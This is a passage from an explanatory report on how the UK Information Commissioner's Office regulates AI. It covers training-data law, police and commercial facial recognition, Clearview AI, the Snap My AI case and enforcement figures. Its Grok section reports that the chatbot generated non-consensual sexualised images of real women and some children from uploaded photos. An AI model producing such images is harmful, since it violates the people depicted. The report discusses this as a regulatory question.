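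Whether a model contains personal data matters to companies other than its developer. DeepSeek and Stability AI, for example, let other companies download some of their models. If a downloaded model contains personal data, a British firm that runs it on its own servers may be storing information about thousands of strangers, and may need a lawful basis for doing so. The Court of Appeal's reasoning in the DSG case complicates this, because the court asked whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person. A developer that kept its training set can check a model's output against the original page, but a firm that has only the model may not be able to. The same file could therefore be personal data for the developer but not for the firm. No tribunal has yet decided this point for a language model.

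### Why no Article 9 condition fits

The ICO's position on special category data is stricter in principle than its position on ordinary personal data. The ICO says that foundation model developers are probably processing such data, intentionally or not, unless they can show that their datasets contain none. Its intention test for inferred data does not help developers with explicit statements, such as a man writing that he has diabetes, because nothing has to be inferred.

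Article 9 lists ten conditions, and most concern situations far from AI training, such as employment, medical treatment and legal claims. A developer cannot get explicit consent from millions of strangers. The condition for substantial public interest depends on purposes set out in the 2018 Act, such as preventing fraud, and training a general-purpose model is not among them. Two others look more promising:

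- *Data the person has manifestly made public.* This may cover the man's own posts under his real name on an open website. It does not cover his sister's post about his illness, a leaked medical record or a newspaper article about him, and a scraper collects all of these together.
- *Scientific research.* The 2025 Act confirms that commercial research can count as scientific. The developer must still show that its research is in the public interest and meets the law's safeguards, which is difficult if it is building a product from all the text it can find.

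Hunton reports that the ICO warned these conditions are unlikely to cover all the special category data in a training set. Where no condition applies, the ICO recommends that developers avoid collecting the data or filter it out.

Filtering will reduce the problem but not end it. Suppose a dataset contains two million sentences about the health of identifiable people and a filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 20,000 still need an Article 9 condition, because the article has no exception for small amounts or honest mistakes. Filters also have trouble recognising meaning. A search for "HIV" may miss a man's remark that his clinic has changed his tablets and his viral load is down.

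European regulators have proposed a way around this in their draft guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping, which Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, compares with the ICO's position. The EDPB accepts that a developer often cannot know whether it will capture special category data until it has done so. It suggests that small amounts collected incidentally may fall outside the Article 9 ban, case by case, if four conditions hold:

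- the processing resembles what a search engine does;
- the developer did not mean to collect the data;
- it was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand whether the scraping would capture such data;
- the developer takes measures to stop the data spreading.

The board draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about links to sensitive information in search results. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban binds a search engine only within the limits of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The ruling still carries weight in British courts because it predates the end of the Brexit transition. But the ICO had already doubted in 2024 that the search engine cases apply to AI developers, and a developer that relied on the board's draft in Britain would have to overcome that objection. The EU's regulators may be more lenient than the ICO on this point if the final guidelines keep the four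 conditions.

Jameson otherwise finds the two approaches broadly aligned, with differences in practical detail and in the documents they require.

### What the companies changed and what they promised

The ICO says the ten developers "have made, or committed to make" changes, but its announcement does not match each change to a company. Two other accounts provide some of this detail.

Changes already made:

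- Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products. The policy now explains the distinct purposes for which it processes personal data over the life of a model.
- Some developers published separate privacy notices about model training or rewrote their existing ones.

Commitments:

- Apple said it would update its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment. Both will cover its purposes in processing training data, its safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude material.
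- Other developers promised to revise their assessments and privacy policies and to supply evidence that their training approaches are effective.

The Anthropic and Apple examples come from Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, and the rest from TLT. Privacy Laws & Business names the other eight as companies that have made changes. The ICO's own wording also covers promised changes, so the list doesn't show that any of the eight has finished. The ICO also reports "stronger mechanisms for people to exercise their rights" but doesn't say which are already working.

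Most of these changes are to documents. Better documents have some value, because a person can object to a purpose only if the company states it, and the ICO can hold a company to a written assessment. Changes that would affect a model more directly, such as collecting less data or filtering out health information, are harder to find. Apple's promise to describe its exclusion filters comes closest, but Apple already has those filters.

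### Where the law and the technology conflict

Alongside its findings, the ICO acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, including data protection by design, the duty to build safeguards into a system from the start. It said it was "proactively raising these boundaries of the law with Government".

This is hard to reconcile with the ICO's other message, that complexity does not excuse non-compliance. If no Article 9 condition covers a broad scrape and no filter catches everything, a developer may be unable to comply fully while training a large model on web text. The ICO could order developers to stop, but it says it will act where avoidable harms arise, which implies some tolerance for breaches that nobody yet knows how to avoid. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the ICO describing its approach as "pragmatic, evidence-based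 and proportionate".

The ICO has not said what change it wants from the government. Ministers could, for instance, use their power under the 2018 Act to add an Article 9 condition for sensitive data that a developer collects by accident and takes reasonable steps to remove. Both Houses would have to approve it. This would let careful developers operate lawfully and let the ICO punish careless ones, without assuming that perfect filtering is possible. The objection is that Parliament would be changing the law to fit what the companies had already done, at the expense of people who never agreed to it. The effect would depend largely on how strictly the condition defined reasonable steps.

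### What the commitments are worth

Burt (2026), in *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*, asked what happens when a very large company ignores the law. The ICO says it is monitoring progress, but its announcement includes no deadlines and no consequences for breaking a commitment. Breaking one is not an offence, so the ICO would have to prove the underlying breach, as it would against a company that had promised nothing, although a company that had read the ICO's criticisms could hardly plead ignorance.

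The Royal Free's undertaking was no more binding, but the public knew its terms and could read the ICO's verdict on them two years later. Outsiders know only a few examples of comparable terms for the ten developers. A campaign group could compare Apple's privacy documents before and after an update, but it could not tell whether a legitimate interests assessment had improved, because companies do not have to publish those assessments.

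Supervision has a practical advantage over litigation. TikTok accepted its 2023 fine only in September 2026, when it withdrew its appeals. In less time, the ICO obtained at least some changes from ten companies, including one based in China against which it would have struggled to enforce a fine. X.AI's removal from the programme also showed the others that the ICO could move from talks to a formal investigation.

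That threat works best on matters the ICO can verify. It can read a privacy notice, but whether a filter works or a model leaks personal data is a technical question. A developer's evidence on such questions will tend to favour the developer. The ICO has not announced that it has used its new power to demand an expert's report on any of the ten developers.

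## How has the ICO dealt with facial recognition?

The ICO began investigating facial recognition several years before it questioned chatbot developers, and it has used stronger powers in its facial recognition cases. It has audited police forces, ordered a leisure company to stop scanning its staff's faces, and fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of people from the web. Clearview's appeal has become the main test of the ICO's powers over companies abroad.

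### How face matching works

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, measures its features and records them as a list of numbers called a *template*. To identify someone, it compares their template with those in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. It reports only the pairs that score above a threshold set by the operator. A high score is evidence that two faces look similar, but it doesn't prove that they belong to the same person, because strangers can look alike. The software can also miss a match, because two photographs of one person can look different.

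Police in England and Wales use facial recognition in three ways. In *live* facial recognition, cameras in a public place compare every passer-by's face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In *retrospective* searches, officers compare a still image, perhaps from a shop's CCTV, with stored photographs after the event. Some forces are also trying *operator-initiated* checks, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone to check their identity on the spot.

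The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how much search results depend on the threshold, the similarity score required for a match. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database, which holds records from forces across the country. It photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold returns candidates even when the person is not in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who were absent, but it found only 92% of those who were present.

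Even a low error rate matters when police scan a crowd. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera that wrongly flags one face in 10,000. It will wrongly flag about five people. If only two people on the watchlist pass by that day, most of the alerts will be wrong even if the camera flags both.

A photograph is usually ordinary personal data. It becomes biometric data when software turns it into a template that can identify the person, and biometric data is special category data when an organisation uses it to identify someone. In *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, the ICO says that the vast majority of cases it has seen involve special category data. A till that estimates whether customers are over 18 without identifying them may not be processing special category data. The law is stricter about identification partly because people cannot change their faces as they can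 a password, and a camera can scan their faces from a distance without their cooperation.

Companies that identify people this way therefore need an Article 9 condition. The police follow a separate part of the 2018 Act, which generally requires their use to be "strictly necessary". According to Hunton's *UK ICO Considers Application of Data Protection Law* (2025), the ICO expects a force to show that no less intrusive method could achieve the same purpose.

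### The 2019 opinion and the Bridges case

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017 and may have scanned 500,000 faces over the next two years. Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, passed the cameras while shopping that December and again at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he asked the High Court to rule that the force had acted unlawfully. Elizabeth Denham intervened in the case, which allowed her to make legal arguments without being a party to it. The court dismissed his claim in September 2019 but agreed with Bridges and Denham that the force was processing the biometric data of everyone it scanned, including people not on the watchlist.

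Denham published a formal opinion on police use of facial recognition the next month, setting out how she read the law but not binding anyone. She wrote that a force must meet the strict necessity test even for passers-by whose templates it deletes almost at once, and must have an impact assessment and a written policy. She thought a force could more easily justify a short operation with a small, specific watchlist than continuous scanning of everyone in a place. She also asked the government for a binding statutory code.

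Bridges appealed, Denham intervened again, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds:

- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.
- The force's impact assessment was defective because it assumed that the scanning did not breach people's right to privacy.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

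The judges did not ban the technology, and they rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him had been disproportionate. They objected that the force had never checked whether the software was biased, but they did not find that it was. Peters reports in *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use* that South Wales Police now says it follows the national guidance introduced after the case.

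### What the ICO found when it audited the police

The ICO made police use of facial recognition a priority in its AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025 and began auditing forces that agreed to take part. In August, ICO (2025) reported a "high level of assurance" about the procedures at South Wales Police and Gwent Police, which it had audited together. The auditors looked at staff training, impact assessments and how long the forces kept images, but did not test the technology in detail.

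A year later the ICO had finished five audits, and its conclusions were less favourable. *Facial recognition in policing* reports that police forces generally had a documented lawful basis and did not use more data than they needed in live operations, but complied less well in retrospective searches. The ICO wanted urgent improvements in senior oversight and training, in records of what images forces held and shared, in how they obtained images and how long they kept them, and in checks for accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the forces accepted 93 of the ICO's 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part.

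Greater Manchester Police received the weakest rating, "limited" assurance for its retrospective searches, because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what. West Yorkshire Police received a "reasonable" rating for both live and retrospective use.

The ICO published its audit of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition in November 2026. It rated both retrospective and live use "reasonable" but made 18 recommendations about retrospective use and 11 about live use. All three urgent recommendations concerned retrospective searches. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the force's data protection officer appeared "detached" from managing these searches, and that the ICO could not confirm whether investigators deleted their search images on time. For live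 use, the force did not refresh its training or officially record who had completed it.

Fraser Sampson, the government's former Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, pointed out in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* that many of the ICO's recommendations repeat what the law already requires. He was struck that one force was still exceeding the time limit for keeping custody photographs of people it had never charged or convicted. In 2012 the High Court told the Metropolitan Police to revise its policy on such photographs within "months rather than years", and Sampson counted 170 months since then. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that Merseyside Police also found about 300,000 photographs overdue for deletion and has held back from using facial recognition because of them.

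The audits are better evidence of how forces manage facial recognition than of how accurate it is, as the Essex case shows. Essex Police's impact assessment recorded one false match in 383,000 live scans. But Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes a separate evaluation, which found that the system identified only about half the people on the watchlist who passed it, and that its performance varied by sex and ethnicity. A high match threshold would explain both the low number of false matches and the high number of missed people. The force paused its use of the cameras.

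### The bias in the national database

Police across the UK search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, making around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test. They were still using a version of the software, made by the German company Cognitec, that dates from 2020. The laboratory's most serious findings came from searches at a threshold of 0.8 for people who were not in the test database, so that every match was false:

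| Person in the photograph | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |

In 10,000 such searches, the software would return a false match about four times if the person in the photograph was white and about 550 times if the person was Black. Officers are supposed to examine each result, so a false match does not necessarily lead to an arrest. The person at risk is usually someone in the database who resembles the person in the photograph. The figures for Black women come from only 60 volunteers, each photographed several times, so the true rate could be rather different. The laboratory still found the differences between groups too large to be due to chance.

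At the 0.9 threshold the false matches disappeared, but detection rates still varied by race. The software found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. ID Tech Wire reports that the laboratory had also found racial bias at low thresholds, but not at high ones, in an earlier test of the NEC system that some forces use with live cameras.

The police learned of the problem in 2024 and raised the threshold, which reduced both false and correct matches. In November 2024, after officers complained about the effect on their work, the National Police Chiefs' Council lowered it again, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A lower threshold helps investigators find suspects, but the extra false matches mainly affect women and Black and Asian people.

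The ICO did not hear about the bias until a year later. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), since the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO was already auditing forces that searched the database with this software. The delay shows that when supervision depends on cooperation, the ICO may not learn about a problem unless the organisation mentions it.

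The Home Office said that trained staff and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant difference between groups. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). In August 2026 the ICO said it was monitoring whether false matches had harmed anyone and might take further action. It had not ordered the police to stop using the old algorithm, and that autumn the government still planned to introduce the replacement in 2027.

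### The argument over police use

Ministers and police leaders say that facial recognition catches people who would otherwise escape. The Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, argued that the moratorium that campaigners had demanded would have stopped the police from making such arrests and learning to use the technology safely.

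The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, also sees benefits. Its November 2026 report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, says retrospective searches let forces identify suspects and missing people without circulating their pictures in the media. But the inspectors found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their results. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central count of arrests or convictions resulting from live cameras, so its claim about "thousands of dangerous criminals" is hard to test.

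Campaigners focus on innocent people who become suspects. Big Brother Watch cites a man who spent nine hours in custody after a wrongful arrest. It accepts that retrospective searches may be acceptable if the law limits them as it limits the use of DNA and fingerprints, but objects to searches of photographs that police hold unlawfully. The inspectors' findings support its criticism of officers who treat a match as proof, as investigators did not always look for other evidence before they acted. In a Home Office survey of people licensed to search the database, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identity, which it does not. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on the subject in the past year.

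This weakens the Home Office's main defence, that human checks prevent a biased result from harming anyone. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to a wrongful arrest, but poor records make that difficult. The public seems to want the checks. In the ICO's research, 81% of people agreed that officers should review matches manually. But 61% put effectiveness ahead of transparency, and accepted that police might not always tell the public about their use of facial recognition if it made people safer.

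The ICO and campaigners also disagree about whether existing law is enough. In August 2025 the ICO (2025) said that facial recognition "does not operate in a legal vacuum", because data protection law covers it. Campaigners replied that no statute deals specifically with police use, and the inspectors later agreed that legislation had not kept up. The ICO has partly accepted this. In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), it welcomed the government's aim of making the law clearer but wanted data protection law to remain central.

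The government has promised a specific law on police facial recognition in its Police Reform Bill. It has also promised an independent body with the power to pause deployments, and intends to require independent evidence that a system does not discriminate. If Parliament agrees, the police will have something close to the binding code Denham requested in 2019, but another body may take over much of the ICO's role in supervising them. The ICO has asked the government to clarify how any new body's role will fit with those of existing regulators.

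### Shops, schools and workplaces

Denham published a second opinion in June 2021, on live facial recognition by businesses and other organisations in public places. The ICO's *The use of LFR in public places* (2021) warns that such systems often collect biometric data automatically, so people may have no real choice about it. Under the opinion, a business must show that it needs the system for a specific purpose and that a less intrusive method would not work. For example, a shopping centre that wants to measure how long visitors stay could count them without identifying anyone. Denham said at the time that none of the organisations whose cases the ICO had completed could fully justify their use of the technology, and that all had stopped or abandoned their plans.

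The ICO has since accepted the use of facial recognition to alert shop staff to suspected thieves. In March 2023 it closed an investigation into Facewatch, a British company that provides such alerts. Facewatch had agreed to changes, including limiting its watchlist to repeat offenders and people suspected of serious offences, and the ICO concluded that the company had a legitimate purpose. Retailers have continued to adopt such systems. In 2025 Asda tested a system in five shops in Greater Manchester, and Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*.

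The ICO was stricter with Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres. In February 2024 it ordered the company and several associated organisations to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record staff attendance. They had processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. Serco argued that it needed the scans because employees had made mistakes on paper sign-in sheets and misused identity cards.

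The ICO rejected this because Serco had not shown that less intrusive methods, such as checking the sheets or disciplining staff who clocked in for colleagues, would fail to fix those problems. Serco had also offered staff no alternative and had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid, so employees were no freer to refuse than job applicants are. The ICO gave the organisations three months to destroy the biometric data they had no legal duty to keep. Serco said it would comply, but pointed out that the ICO had known about the system for some years.

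In July 2024 the ICO reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had introduced facial recognition for lunch payments without first completing an impact assessment. The school had assumed parents agreed unless they returned a form saying otherwise, which is not valid consent.

### Clearview AI

Clearview's software copies pictures of faces from websites and social media into a searchable database. A customer, typically a police officer, uploads a photograph and gets back matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. By 2022 the company had more than 20 billion images from around the world. It had offered trials to British police but no longer had customers in the UK.

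When John Edwards fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, he also ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. He found that Clearview had no lawful basis, had not told people what it was doing and had no process for eventually deleting their data. It also asked people for more information, including photographs, if they wanted to know whether they were in the database. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which first considered whether the ICO had any power over the company, a question that raised two separate issues.

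*Territorial scope* is where the law applies. Clearview had no British customers, so the ICO had to rely on the rule for foreign companies whose processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. *Material scope* is which activities the law covers, wherever they happen. Clearview argued that its customers were foreign police and security agencies, and that data protection law did not cover the activities of foreign governments.

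In October 2023 the ICO lost its case against Clearview when the tribunal agreed with it on the territorial issue but with Clearview on the material one. According to Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI*, the judges thought Clearview's work was related to its clients' monitoring of people, but that the clients were foreign governments whose activities fell outside the law. The tribunal did not rule that Clearview had treated anyone lawfully. Stephenson Harwood explains that the decision cast doubt on whether the ICO could regulate foreign technology companies that served foreign law enforcement, even if they used the data of people in Britain.

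The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal, where Privacy International intervened. In October 2025 the judges upheld three of the ICO's four grounds. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that they agreed Clearview's processing related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and held that selling to foreign agencies did not exempt the company from the law. They also held that the earlier tribunal had misread the exclusion for activities outside the scope of EU law. That exclusion protects matters that EU countries kept for themselves, such as their own national security. It does not cover a private company's commercial business merely because the customer is a foreign state.

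Legal IT Insider's *Clearview AI's UK ruling* reports that the ruling also interpreted monitoring broadly, to include software that automatically collects and profiles people's data without a human watching them. For example, a Texas company might copy the voices of British podcasters and sell foreign intelligence agencies a tool that names the speaker in a recording. On the Upper Tribunal's reasoning, the ICO could act against the company even if it had no British customers.

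The decision matters less for the big chatbot developers, because the law already covers them for offering their services in the UK. It matters most for a company abroad that uses British people's data but sells only elsewhere. Such a company could still argue that it is not monitoring anyone if it copies web pages just to teach a model English, whereas Clearview's product exists to identify people.

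The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to consider whether Clearview had broken the law and the size of the fine. On 19 December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction, and Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) described that appeal as still to come in March 2026. If Clearview wins, the fine and the order will fall. If it loses, it can still contest them before the First-tier Tribunal, and the ICO might then have to enforce them against a company with no office in Britain.

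## Does the ICO act firmly enough against AI companies?

Critics say the ICO rarely punishes anyone, and the ICO answers that working with companies changes their behaviour more than punishing them does. Its two formal investigations into chatbots are evidence for both sides. The ICO closed its case against Snap's My AI without a penalty after Snap rewrote its risk assessment, and its investigation into X.AI's Grok was still open in October 2026.

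### Snap's My AI

Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all its UK users on 19 April. My AI is a chatbot inside the app, built on OpenAI's GPT models. Snap sends OpenAI each message a user types, some of their earlier messages, whether they are under 18 and, if they have shared their location, their city. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023, and the ICO was particularly concerned about those aged 13 to 17.

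Snap asked the ICO for a meeting in March, after first launching its chatbot, and the two met on 20 April, the day after the chatbot became available to every UK user. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap then declined to share its data protection impact assessment because it was still updating the document. The ICO sent an information notice on 19 May, and by 5 June the ICO had four complete versions of the assessment.

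On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap with a preliminary enforcement notice, a draft order that the company can comment on. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) said a final order might have forced Snap to withdraw its My AI chatbot in the UK until it had assessed the risks properly. John Edwards said the provisional findings suggested a "worrying failure", according to DT Next's *UK issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its 'My AI' chatbot*.

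The ICO provisionally found faults in all four parts of Snap's impact assessment, and Snap addressed them in a fifth version:

| Required part | Fault in the earlier versions | What Snap added |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the processing | Did not explain how Snap used messages for advertising or how long it kept data | A step-by-step account of what Snap shares with OpenAI and with Microsoft, which supplies the advertisements, and how long it keeps each type of data |
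| Necessity and proportionality | Did not consider how a chatbot differs from a search box | A discussion of whether people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine |
| Risks to people | One-word ratings without reasons | Seven risks, with reasons for each rating, and a separate assessment for teenagers |
| Measures against the risks | No extra measures for teenagers in the first two versions | Age-appropriate answers, simpler notices and a way for parents to see whether their child uses My AI |

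The ICO also accused Snap of failing to consult it. A company must consult the ICO if its risk assessment finds that a high risk would remain even with safeguards. All four early versions of Snap's assessment recorded such a risk to teenagers and said that Snap accepted it. Snap replied that the real rating was medium, and that someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed the mistake in later versions. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed witness statement. The ICO accepted the explanation, but remarked that Snap had repeated an important error four times in a process Snap called rigorous.

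Snap sent the fifth version of its assessment on 22 November 2023 and argued its case at a hearing in December. The ICO closed the investigation on 21 May 2024. It had drafted the order to make Snap produce a proper assessment, and it no longer had grounds for the order once Snap had done so.

That reasoning justifies dropping the order, but it does not address the launch. The law requires a company to complete the assessment before processing begins, and My AI had been running for nearly nine months when Snap produced one that satisfied the ICO. The ICO called the earlier risk assessments "cursory" but made no final finding that Snap had broken the law by launching with them. It did not discuss a reprimand or a fine in its decision.

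The ICO also left much of the product unexamined. It did not decide whether Snap had a lawful basis for using people's messages, or whether Snap could keep them until users deleted them or closed their accounts. It did not endorse Snap's prediction that people would be more cautious with a chatbot than with a search engine. That prediction is doubtful for a product that Snap called an "AI best friend" in an internal document.

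In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), Stephen Almond called the Snap case a "warning shot for industry". Lawyers took a milder message from it. Slaughter and May wrote in *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on genAI enforcement* that the ICO was keeping its promise to be a pro-innovation regulator, at least for now. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons stressed how much Snap had gained by engaging with the ICO. A company could conclude that it can launch first and fix its paperwork if the ICO objects.

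But the case also shows that a formal threat can work quickly. Snap had produced four poor assessments in about three months. Less than seven weeks after the ICO threatened to take My AI off the market, Snap produced an assessment that the ICO accepted.

### Grok

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company X.AI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that most of the people shown were women and some were children. Some users asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini, and others shared the results on Musk's social network X. The ICO contacted the companies that month. On 3 February the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into X.AI and X Internet Unlimited Company, which the Irish Data Protection Commission supervises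 for the EU.

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph and asks Grok to undress her. Both the photograph and the fake image are her personal data. The ICO is considering three questions:

- Did the companies process people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently? The woman has not consented, and it is hard to see how any company could show that its interest in making the picture outweighs hers.
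- Did they build safeguards into Grok to stop it producing such images?
- Did they identify the risks of altering pictures of real people, and reduce them? RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026) lists this among the duties that apply to high-risk processing.

The companies could argue that the man is responsible because he chose to make the image. The second question matters most here because only the companies could decide what Grok would refuse to do.

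X said it had introduced measures to address the problem, according to The Independent's *Data regulator investigating X over sexual images created by Grok chatbot*. If those measures work, the ICO may have less need for an order, as with Snap. But they would do nothing for a woman whose fake picture has already spread, whereas a late risk assessment can still protect future users. The ICO would find it harder to justify closing this case without a finding about past conduct.

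Ofcom opened its own investigation into X in January under the Online Safety Act. The Act covers only some chatbots, so Ofcom could not investigate X.AI over illegal images made with the separate Grok service, according to The Independent's *UK investigation launched into X over Grok AI's sexual images*. Data protection law does not have this gap, and the law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot* (2026), called the ICO's investigation arguably the more straightforward of the two.

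Creating such images or asking for them became an offence on 6 February, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). The offence lets the police act against users, while the ICO's investigation concerns the companies. On 17 February, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the use of EU residents' data.

When the ICO opened its Grok investigation, it said it had not yet decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach. In October, eight months later, it described the investigation as ongoing. That is not yet unusual, since the Snap investigation took 11 months from its formal start to the decision. But the Snap case was mostly about documents, while in the Grok case the ICO has to establish how a model and its filters worked at the time.

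### The figures

The ICO reports its work by financial year, from April to March. The figures for enforcement notices in this table are those under data protection law:

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines under the UK GDPR | 2 | 8 |
| Fines under PECR, the marketing and cookie rules | 9 | 10 |
| Value of all fines | £4.4 million | £33.8 million |
| Enforcement notices | 0 | 2 |
| Reprimands | 9 | 7 |
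| Complaints answered within six months | 98.4% | 69.5% |

The later figures come mainly from *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), and the total value of the fines comes from MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026). For the earlier year, the value of the fines comes from Lewis Silkin's *Data decisions and a new direction* (2025) and the number of PECR fines from SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*. In 2023/24 the ICO imposed fines of almost £16 million and issued 31 reprimands.

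The value of fines fell sharply and then rose to more than double its 2023/24 level, while reprimands kept falling. A few large cases explain most of the increase, including fines of £14.47 million for Reddit and £14 million for the outsourcing company Capita. URM Consulting's *Analysis of Enforcement Action by the ICO in 2025* found that the total number of fines, reprimands and enforcement notices fell from 62 in calendar year 2024 to 31 in 2025. Privacy Laws & Business (2026) also noted the fall, but added that the ICO aimed a larger share of its actions at private companies.

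These totals do not separate AI from other subjects. The ICO's *Objective 1* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, describes data protection fines on seven organisations. Four had lost records or failed to protect them, two had misused children's data, and Police Scotland had copied everything on a person's phone. None of the fines concerned an AI model. The penalties and orders closest to AI in the ICO's recent published cases were against Clearview and Serco Leisure, both over biometrics. The ICO has not announced a fine or a final order over a generative model.

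AI features more in the ICO's audits. It audited suppliers of recruitment tools in 2024 and had published six audits of police facial recognition by November 2026. But these audits relied on the organisations' cooperation and ended in recommendations.

### What the Reddit and TikTok fines show

The ICO fined Reddit in February 2026 because the site had no robust way of checking users' ages and therefore no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13. In 2023 it fined TikTok for allowing up to 1.4 million British children under 13 onto the platform. These cases show that the ICO will fine a large foreign platform for using data without a lawful basis. Whether a company has a lawful basis is also the main legal question about AI training.

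A case against an AI developer would be harder to prove than the one about children's consent. Children under 13 cannot consent to an online service for themselves, so the ICO had a clear age limit to apply. A developer that relies on legitimate interests can argue that it meets the necessity and balancing tests, and would probably bring expert evidence on both.

Even the simpler cases are slow. TikTok lost a procedural argument before the First-tier Tribunal in July 2025, more than two years after the ICO fined it, and then got permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal. MLex reports that in July 2026 appeals were pending against £18.3 million of the previous year's fines, more than half the total.

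### The critics' case

David Erdos, a legal academic at Cambridge, argues that the GDPR promised strong enforcement and that the ICO has systematically moved away from strong enforcement. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, Erdos (2025) pointed out that the ICO issued two fines and no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR that year, while Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines. He described a "severe and serious weakening" of regulation.

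The difference of a hundred to one is too large to explain away, although the comparison is imperfect. Germany divides the work among federal and state regulators, a simple count treats a fine on a local shop like a fine on Reddit, and the ICO's results improved the next year. Erdos's point about reprimands still holds, since their number fell again.

In November 2025, campaigners, academics and lawyers wrote to MPs to object to the number of fines the ICO had issued and to its failure to formally investigate the Afghan data leak. Their letter, published by the Open Rights Group, argued that the leak was serious enough to investigate because it endangered people's lives, and that the ICO's failure to do so showed how far its standards had slipped. The ICO answers that the Ministry of Defence carried out its own investigation under ICO oversight, and that a court injunction and highly classified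 material made the case difficult. The ICO has since reviewed which staff need higher security clearance, which suggests that it was not fully prepared to investigate the most secretive parts of government.

Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from lawyers who advise companies. Bishop and colleagues, of the law firm Stephenson Harwood, calculate that the ICO formally investigated only 2% of the data breaches reported to it in 2025/26. It closed 91% with informal advice and 7% with no further action. They write that this may bring organisations "a degree of comfort", and that a cooperative company will probably face informal action at most. They also suggest that slow complaint handling gives a company more time to put things right. This is sensible advice to clients, but critics could cite it as proof that businesses do not expect to be punished.

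An applicant rejected by software, or a woman whose photograph Grok has altered, may have no affordable remedy other than complaining to the ICO. The ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, almost double the previous year's total. It aims to answer 80% within 90 days but managed 23% in the last quarter of the year, according to its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026). The average open complaint was 124 days old, up from 74 a year earlier. Staff working through this backlog cannot also investigate AI companies, and a firmer policy would not by itself give the ICO more investigators.

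### The ICO's case

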